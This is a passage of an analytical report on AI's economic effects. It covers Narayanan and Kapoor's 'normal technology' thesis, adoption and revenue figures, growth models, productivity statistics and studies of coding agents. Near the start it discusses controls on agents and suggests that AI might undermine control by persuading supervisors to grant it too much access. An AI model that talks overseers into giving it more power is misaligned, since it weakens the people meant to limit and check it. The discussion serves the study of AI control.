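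### Capability, power and the work of control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge, tools and technology. An AI system's power likewise depends on both its capability and the access and permissions people give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing and hope to stop that growth from turning into dangerous power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about this and concentrate on making sure that powerful systems have acceptable aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting power is more practical, because engineers already know many ways to restrict what a machine can do.

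Suppose a company uses these controls together on an agent that pays its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can read invoices and pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones. A circuit breaker halts all payments once the day's total passes a limit, and a fail-safe stops money from leaving if the software malfunctions. Monitoring alerts an employee to unusual invoices, and an auditor checks a sample of past payments every month. The company doesn't have anyone approve each payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring approval for every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, so people would either approve everything without looking or lose business to less careful competitors.

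"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work has already shifted in a similar way, from manual labour to supervising machines. The paper also cites the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who, besides driving, inspect their vehicles, protect the freight, handle paperwork and deal with customers. Software will take over highway driving long before the rest of the job.

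Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of this control, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. The record of self-driving cars supports this view. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four developers, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give a counterexample, social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do and companies have had less reason to fix them. By the same reasoning, the market would punish an agent that crashes a customer's database more than one that gradually worsens a company's hiring decisions. If competition can push firms to drop approvals, it could also push them to weaken monitoring, and *AI as Normal Technology* relies on regulation to prevent that.

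The argument also assumes that AI can't talk people into giving it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This falls just short of contradicting the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection in their 2025 essay to an earlier experiment in which participants gave up a £20 bonus. But a supervisor may also willingly grant an agent too much access, so AI may be able to undermine control without persuading people to act against their own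 interests.

### What the adoption figures measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked only about use in producing goods or services, so a firm that used a chatbot just for marketing or accounts could reasonably answer no. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the share answering yes rose from about one in ten to more than one in six. That jump reflects the new wording rather than a surge in adoption, so the two series can't be read as one trend.

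*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that, on the newer question alone, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half would be using it by about spring 2031, or by the end of 2029 if adoption follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. A shop whose owner asks a chatbot for one slogan counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Respondents may also not know what AI their staff use, which lowers the figure, or may count older software as AI, which raises it.

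Large firms are adopting agents faster. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026 by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Both figures depend on judgement, because managers may disagree about whether a large pilot counts as scaling, and few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that changed in the year. More use with no wider effect on profit is consistent with the history of electrification, but it would also happen if the agents weren't very useful.

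The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Sherwood News (2026), citing the finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | Sherwood News (2026), citing the finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | The Business Times (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | near $70 billion | Axios (September 2026), citing unnamed sources |
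| Anthropic | July 2026 | over $65 billion | Reuters (August 2026), citing one source |

Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $70 billion means about $5.8 billion earned in a month, not $70 billion earned over a year. OpenAI's apparent rise of nearly $30 billion in seven weeks may partly reflect different definitions, and neither company's latest figure comes from audited accounts. The two figures add up to about $135 billion, less than half a percent of American output even if every customer were American.

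Revenue is the best evidence against slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on measuring how intensively people use AI as well as how many have access to it, and payments reflect intensity better than a yes-or-no survey. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025. But customers may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, and use could be growing rapidly among software companies while remaining very low elsewhere.

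User counts are weaker evidence. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this measured curiosity and that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. Their example stops too early, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025. How people used the product supports their argument better. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, a product change that removed a barrier better models alone had not removed.

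Headline figures about AI use in professions need the same care. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its figure included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. An article in Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

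### Could agents remove the barriers themselves?

Steve Newman, who examined the essay in *Lab vs. Life* on his blog Second Thoughts, suggests that advocates of fast timelines would argue that a capable agent might adapt itself to the firm, whereas factories had to adapt to electric motors. The agent could read the company's documents, learn its software and write whatever code is needed to connect the two. These advocates might add that a few bold startups or lightly regulated countries could adopt agents first and outcompete everyone else, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. If so, the slow adoption of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how quickly agents will spread.

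Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A regulator still has to approve a medical device, and drug trials still take time. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining delays tend to be elsewhere. In fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, which creates more work for each without benefiting either.

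The sepsis tool partly supports both sides. A good agent might have noticed that the antibiotics input gave away the answer, and could have fixed the model in an afternoon, but the hospital would still have had to wait for new patients to fall ill before it could test the new version. Agents should therefore shorten delays from engineering and paperwork much more than delays from biology, law or trust. How much of the economy falls into each group is an empirical question that the comparison with electricity doesn't answer.

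*AI 2027* avoids much of the problem because its feedback loop needs only a few AI companies to adopt agents, and those companies build the agents, know their own software and face few regulations. Its co-author Scott Alexander makes this loop, called recursive self-improvement, central to his response to Narayanan and Kapoor. They answer that the loop would still not produce superintelligence, because building and deploying powerful systems also depends on things outside the laboratory. This is convincing for deployment in hospitals or courts, but less so for AI research, where many experiments need only computers, although those are scarce too.

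### Later essays and what would prove the thesis wrong

Software development is a hard test of the thesis because AI is unusually capable there, adoption has been fast and there are few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities reach some threshold. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, they divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up execution, but they argue that better capabilities alone won't automate the other two parts. If execution takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long as before, and people do most of the remaining work.

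Kapoor and Narayanan have also acknowledged that agents can now work for a long time without help. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither it nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for very long periods.

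Research on AI is harder to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, includes *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had first worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and newer models have appeared since.

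Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but wants extraordinary government action against the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen the defences of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They agree with the *AI 2027* team on some policies, including transparency and outside audits.

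They say that new models alone should not change anyone's mind about their view. They predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so they think people who warmed to the view because GPT-5 was disappointing had misunderstood it. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and they regard the speed of adoption in consequential work as a key measure of whether they are right. AI that clearly beat trained forecasters at predicting elections would refute one of their specific predictions. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform an industry. Once agents have those capabilities, it will become clearer whether barriers outside the technology slow adoption.

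The thesis is still difficult to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core "almost tautological", and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. When asked by the *AI 2027* team, they said 2027 would look much like 2025. Because the thesis is also a recommendation, a company that gave its agents too much power could count as evidence against the prediction or as a failure to follow the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole framework.

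## Economic models of how much agents could raise output

In economists' models, the effect of AI ranges from a rise in productivity too small to notice to growth of 30% a year. The economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over and how much the remaining work will limit total output. If firms adopt agents slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AI takes over only a small share of the work in the first decade. If agents also do research, as in *AI 2027*, productivity can keep rising after they have taken over the existing work.

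### The task-based calculation

A common starting point is to treat the economy as a long list of tasks and ask which of them AI makes cheaper. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, showed that a version of Hulten's theorem then gives the effect on the whole economy:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If an economy spends $1,000 on production and AI cuts the cost of $46 worth of tasks by 14.4%, it saves $6.62 and can produce the same output with 0.66% fewer resources. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used these proportions in the 2024 working paper version of his estimate, and he expected the gain to take ten years. Spread evenly over that period, it adds less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

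Each input came from earlier research:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks by Eloundou and colleagues (2023) |
| Portion of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, with results of 40% and 14% |
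| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 53% | Industry statistics |

The first two inputs multiply to 4.6% and the last two to 14.4%, so the arithmetic is correct, but the inputs themselves are less certain. Svanberg and colleagues studied software that interprets images, and Acemoglu applied their result to language models. One of the two experiments had professionals write short documents with ChatGPT, and the other gave customer support staff an assistant that suggested replies. In both experiments, a person still did the job. Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% might be too high, because the tasks in the experiments are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks reduced his estimate to 0.53%.

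Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and estimated a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their range ran from 0.07, close to his estimate, to 1.24. They read the evidence on the formula's inputs differently, allowing for more exposed tasks, larger savings per task, and falling AI costs that would make more automation profitable. As a check, they also compared AI with electricity and with the computer boom of the late 1990s, and these comparisons suggested a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

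Moderate changes to several inputs are enough to produce a tenfold difference because the formula multiplies them. The changes below are illustrative and are not Aghion and Bunel's own inputs.

| Case | Exposed tasks | Profitable portion | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| More of them profitable | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
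| Larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 60% | 1.5% |
| All three changes | 50% | 50% | 60% | 8.0% |

Capable agents could change all three inputs. An assistant that drafts a reply helps with one step, while an agent can also look up the customer's account, issue the refund and record it, so more tasks become exposed. If the agent does a whole task, the firm saves the full labour cost, less what it spends on computing power and on checking the work. The portion of exposed tasks that is profitable to automate depends on prices and on how much a firm must change before it can use an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the delay that such changes cause. Acemoglu's 0.66% is therefore best read as an estimate for the AI assistants of 2023, adopted slowly, and not as evidence that agents would have a small effect.

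The formula also excludes some of AI's effects by design. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accepts that cheaper tasks raise productivity in roughly this way, but objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole economic impact after excluding the most important channels. For example, productivity growth could double if deep learning let more scientific fields make progress by spending on computing power. Acemoglu did discuss scientific breakthroughs but thought they were unlikely to have large economic effects within ten years. That seems reasonable for new drugs, which need years of trials, but less clearly so for software.

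### When the remaining work limits output

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. When AI makes a large part of production almost free, the effect on output depends on whether people can substitute the cheap part for the expensive part.

A simple model is a country of 100 workers who make only heating systems. Each system takes equal amounts of design and installation labor, so 50 people design and 50 install. If agents do all the design work, the designers can retrain as installers and output doubles. It can't rise further, however good the agents become, because people still have to install every system. If the agents cut design labor by only 90%, output already rises by 82%, so much better agents would add little. If none of the designers can learn to install, output doesn't rise at all.

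Economists call the installation work a bottleneck. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With σ = 0 the two must be combined in fixed proportions, as in the heating example. With a higher σ, customers could partly make up for scarce installation with better design, such as a system that needs fewer visits. If AI makes a share s of all work free, and everyone who did that work moves to the rest, then for any σ below 1 output rises at most by a factor of

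(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.2 million times |

At σ = 1 or above, output has no ceiling, because enough of the free work can make up for any shortage of the rest. The last column is absurd as a prediction, but it shows how much depends on σ, which nobody can observe for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

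Agents work through computers, so the number of jobs that people can do from home roughly indicates how much work agents could do. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that these jobs make up 37% of American employment and 46% of wages. If agents did all of that work for nothing, output would rise to at most 1.85 times its present level with σ = 0, or 3.4 times with σ = 0.5. Actual gains would be smaller, since computing power costs money and many displaced office workers would not move easily into nursing or construction.

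These ceilings are still far above Acemoglu's estimate. Doubling output over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Bottlenecks are therefore an argument against unlimited growth, but they leave plenty of room for fast growth over a decade or two. Acemoglu's estimate is small because he expected AI to make few tasks cheaper within ten years, and those only slightly.

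Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to long-run growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on what remains expensive. Agriculture, for example, became far more productive while shrinking to a small part of rich economies. Aghion and his co-authors showed that an economy can keep automating new tasks every year without growing any faster, because the automated tasks account for a shrinking share of total spending. Their model is one explanation for why growth has been fairly steady during two centuries of automation.

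### When machines can do every task

A factory owner who keeps buying machines today eventually runs short of workers to operate them, so each additional machine adds less output. If machines could do all the essential work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear, and doubling the number of machines would double output.

Suppose output depends only on the stock of machines, and each dollar of machinery produces A dollars of output a year. If people invest a share i of that output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

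g = iA − d

Full automation doesn't by itself cause explosive growth. If machines produce a third of their value in output each year (A = 1/3), people invest a quarter of that output (i = 25%), and 5% of the machines wear out each year (d = 5%), growth is only 3.3% a year. But if better technology raises A to 2/3 and people invest half of what they produce, the stock of machines grows by 28% a year. If A then doubles again, the stock grows by 62% a year.

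The remaining step is to let AI systems do research. A bigger economy can then run more of them, and their discoveries raise A, which makes the economy grow faster still. This extends the feedback loop of *AI 2027* from AI to technology in general. The loop can fade out in the same way if discoveries become harder to find too quickly.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, combines these mechanisms. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. As effective compute increases, AI can carry out a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and people in the model choose how much of that output to reinvest. Users can change the parameters on Epoch AI's website, and many settings lead to output growth of tens of per cent a year.

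Tasks in GATE complement one another, which creates bottlenecks, but the model assumes that a finite amount of effective compute is enough to automate them all. That assumption makes explosive growth possible. In a model where people always do even a few per cent of tasks and σ is below 1, output eventually reaches a ceiling like those in the table. That ceiling may be very high, though. Automating 95% of tasks over 20 years with σ = 0 would allow output to rise twentyfold, or about 16% a year. The difference between that and unlimited growth might not matter much to people living through those two decades.

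In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, examined whether growth could become about ten times faster than it is today. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Broad substitution is a demanding condition because it includes physical work. An agent that writes software can't repair a roof, and a robot that could would need materials, energy and perhaps a permit. Production also depends on land and minerals, which can't be manufactured, although they account for a small share of costs today.

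### What economists and forecasters expect

Economic models don't establish which assumptions are correct, but surveys can show which ones experts believe. The most informative questions ask about growth conditional on a given level of AI progress, since a respondent may expect low growth either because they think AI will improve slowly or because even excellent AI would change the economy little. This distinction matters because the pace of AI progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

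In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and practised forecasters about American growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist expected growth of only a few per cent a year. Over decades that would be a large improvement (an economy growing at 4% is 47% larger after 20 years than one growing at 2%), but it is far below 30%. These answers fit models with strong bottlenecks, but they can't establish whether the bottlenecks would hold, because they are judgements about conditions that no economist has observed.

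In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave surprisingly different dates for two similar versions of the assumption behind explosive growth. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions, so deployment can't be the whole explanation. The first question was about tasks and the second about occupations, which are little more than collections of tasks. The respondents may not have held a settled view.

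Both dates were earlier than in a survey one year before, by 13 years for every task and 48 years for all labour. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular date, and it predates the agents of 2025 and 2026. It does show that many AI researchers who predicted highly capable machines did not take full automation for granted.

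### What the productivity statistics show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour productivity, or output per hour worked, every quarter. Productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew by 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. An annualised rate is the growth a full year would have if every quarter matched this one, so it exaggerates short-term swings. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

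Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for the Productivity Institute in Britain, reported that productivity rose 2.9% over the year to the first quarter, which was faster than in the year to the third quarter. The earlier period included the summer of 2025, when productivity grew at an annualised 5.2%, and the later one excluded it. The 3.6% figure alone suggests that productivity growth is speeding up, while the annual figures suggest that it has slowed, but neither is a reliable guide to the trend.

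Labour productivity growth is steadier when averaged over longer periods. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The increase of 0.7 percentage points is substantial, but the later period includes three years before the release of ChatGPT.

Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment, so total factor productivity is closer to what Acemoglu's formula predicts. It rose by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reported in March. The agency splits the growth in labour productivity into three parts:

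| Contribution, in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' skills and experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) If AI had started to transform the economy in 2025, the first row should have risen, all else being equal, but it nearly halved. But the 2025 figures are preliminary, and one year is weak evidence. According to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, total factor productivity rose by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022 and rose by 1.6% in 2023. Swings of this size would hide a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 could take many years to confirm.

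Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 2023 to 2025, 0.7 points faster than from 2007 to 2019. That 0.7-point difference happens to match Aghion and Bunel's median almost exactly. But productivity also grew by 1.3% a year between 2000 and 2007, when language models could not have been the cause.

Productivity has grown more slowly in the euro area than in the United States, although firms in both can buy the same AI products. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that output per hour rose by about 1% in the euro area between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, and by nearly 7% in the United States. Most of that gap opened before firms anywhere were using agents, so something other than access to AI must explain much of America's lead. Possible causes include cheaper energy, faster growth in demand and a larger technology industry. American firms may also make better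 use of the same tools, but this comparison can't isolate that effect.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the benefits of AI were beginning to appear in the national figures. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, because firms had produced more while hiring fewer people than statisticians first thought. The following month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a figure of 2.2% for the private nonfarm sector.

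Fleming agrees that productivity growth has revived and puts the trend at 2.5%, but he is more cautious about the cause. He cites MIT research on S&P 500 companies, which should be among the earliest adopters of AI. In 2025, half of the technology companies had deeply integrated AI into their business processes, compared with fewer than 6% of the non-technology companies. Another 48% of the non-technology companies had only reached an advanced pilot. If AI is already raising national productivity, most of the gain must be coming from technology companies, and Fleming thinks they are making an important contribution. His trend estimate is also somewhat uncertain, because the statistical filter behind it is least reliable for the most recent quarters, which are the ones in dispute.

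Part of the revival could also be an error in counting hours. The BLS revised hours worked downwards for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Together with a further rise in the fourth quarter of 2025, these revisions lifted the growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Fleming describes how the revised hours could be too low. Employers may include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS but omit them from state unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and are the benchmark for the official statistics. If the omitted workers made up a growing share of the workforce, measured hours would rise too slowly and productivity would appear to grow too fast. An omission that grew by 0.5% of all hours over two years would add about a quarter of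 a percentage point to measured productivity growth in each year. Nobody knows whether this error exists or how large it is.

Spending on AI creates a different problem, because it raises output before AI has made anyone more productive. In late November the Commerce Department revised third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes this to stronger consumer spending and business investment, mostly related to AI. Equipment investment grew at an annualised 21.8%. The 3.6% productivity figure came out before this revision, so the BLS may well raise it.

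A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if its chips then sit idle. Imported chips add nothing to GDP at that point, because statisticians subtract imports, but American construction and engineering work does count. If the people who do this work produce more per hour than the average worker, national productivity rises as the industry expands, even if agents have not yet done anything useful. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel are trying to predict a later increase in productivity, which comes when firms use the computing power to produce other things more cheaply.

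Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reported. Hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, about half as fast as productivity. Labour's falling share is sometimes cited as further evidence of automation. Agents that replace workers would lower the share, but so would rising profits at a few large companies, and the share was declining long before language models existed.

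### Why gains might appear late

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Firms that adopt AI have to reorganise work and develop new procedures, as factory owners did when they electrified, and they also have to clean up their data. This effort is an investment, but the national accounts don't count most of it as output.

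A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. In the second year, ten of them spend all their time redesigning the firm's work around agents, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 20%, although the firm is only 8% more productive than when it started. The statistics understate productivity growth during the reorganisation and overstate it just afterwards.

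Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the size of this effect for computers and software. After they counted the hidden investment, the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. They inferred the value of the investment partly from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a company that has reorganised successfully. Applied to AI, this method would depend on investors being right about which companies will benefit. Estimates would also vary considerably from month to month, since AI was leading a fall in the stock market by late November 2026, according to Khaleej Times.

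The J-curve explains how large productivity gains could follow weak early figures. It doesn't show that the gains will come, because a firm also produces less during a reorganisation that fails. To tell successful reorganisations from failed ones, economists need to compare the output of firms that have finished reorganising with that of similar firms that never started. Software companies are the natural ones to study first, because they began using agents early and keep detailed records of their work.

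## Software development: what coding agents have done to productivity

Researchers can use software companies' records to follow the effect of agents from the first line of code to the released product. Most recent studies find that agents greatly increase the amount of code people write but have a much smaller effect on finished software. The best-known early experiment, however, found that AI made programmers slower.

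### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. They listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

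The study therefore compared two random sets of tasks done by the same people. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, including corrections after review. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

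The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several or writing longer code. Either practice could have inflated the results of earlier field studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes. The main weakness of METR's trial is its narrow scope. These developers knew their projects so well that they worked quickly without help, while the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and it is now a poor guide to how much agents help. The gap between measured and perceived speed is still relevant because many later estimates rely on self-reports.

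### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. (The 4% cut is the uplift of 1.04 in Kokotajlo's calculation.) METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

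The trial required people to do half their tasks without AI. Many no longer wanted to, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

For example, suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial records a saving of 5%.

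The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in the LessWrong forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 in the second trial, which probably made people choosier. Developers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell from the data how much larger.

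METR has since tried a design in which participants can't distort the results by withholding tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. Recruitment is easier because nobody has to work without AI, but the pilot therefore can't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI. It covers only one task.

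### What technical workers say about their own gains

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also used three differently worded questions to ask how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

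METR (2026) prefers the questions about value, because people take on more of the tasks that AI speeds up. A researcher might build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten but gain almost no value from it, because the project hardly needed one.

The survey has no comparison group, so each respondent compares their real work with an imagined month without AI. METR's first trial found this kind of judgement to be wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

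Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among its 16 developers. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right. The survey is weaker evidence of the size of the benefit than of technical workers' feeling that AI helps them much more than it did a year ago.

Outsiders know even less about gains inside AI companies. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

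### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He measured this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.1 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, increased by a factor of 2.3. The company had reached its target after ten months.

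Other things also changed at the company during those months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 requests a month to 26 while the comparison group went from 20 to 23, the estimated effect would be 26 / 23 = 1.13, or a 13% increase. The comparison group included 113 developers who never adopted the tools. He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by about 12% when a developer first adopted it, and multiplied it by 1.46 at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026.

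The main weakness is that developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Someone with a lot of code to write will also use AI more, which can make it look as if the AI caused the extra output. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, and it depends on the statistical method. The average effect over all the months after adoption is 42% in the basic model, but only 14% or 18% in two models that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, and neither of those estimates is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these two models understate a gain that grows over time.

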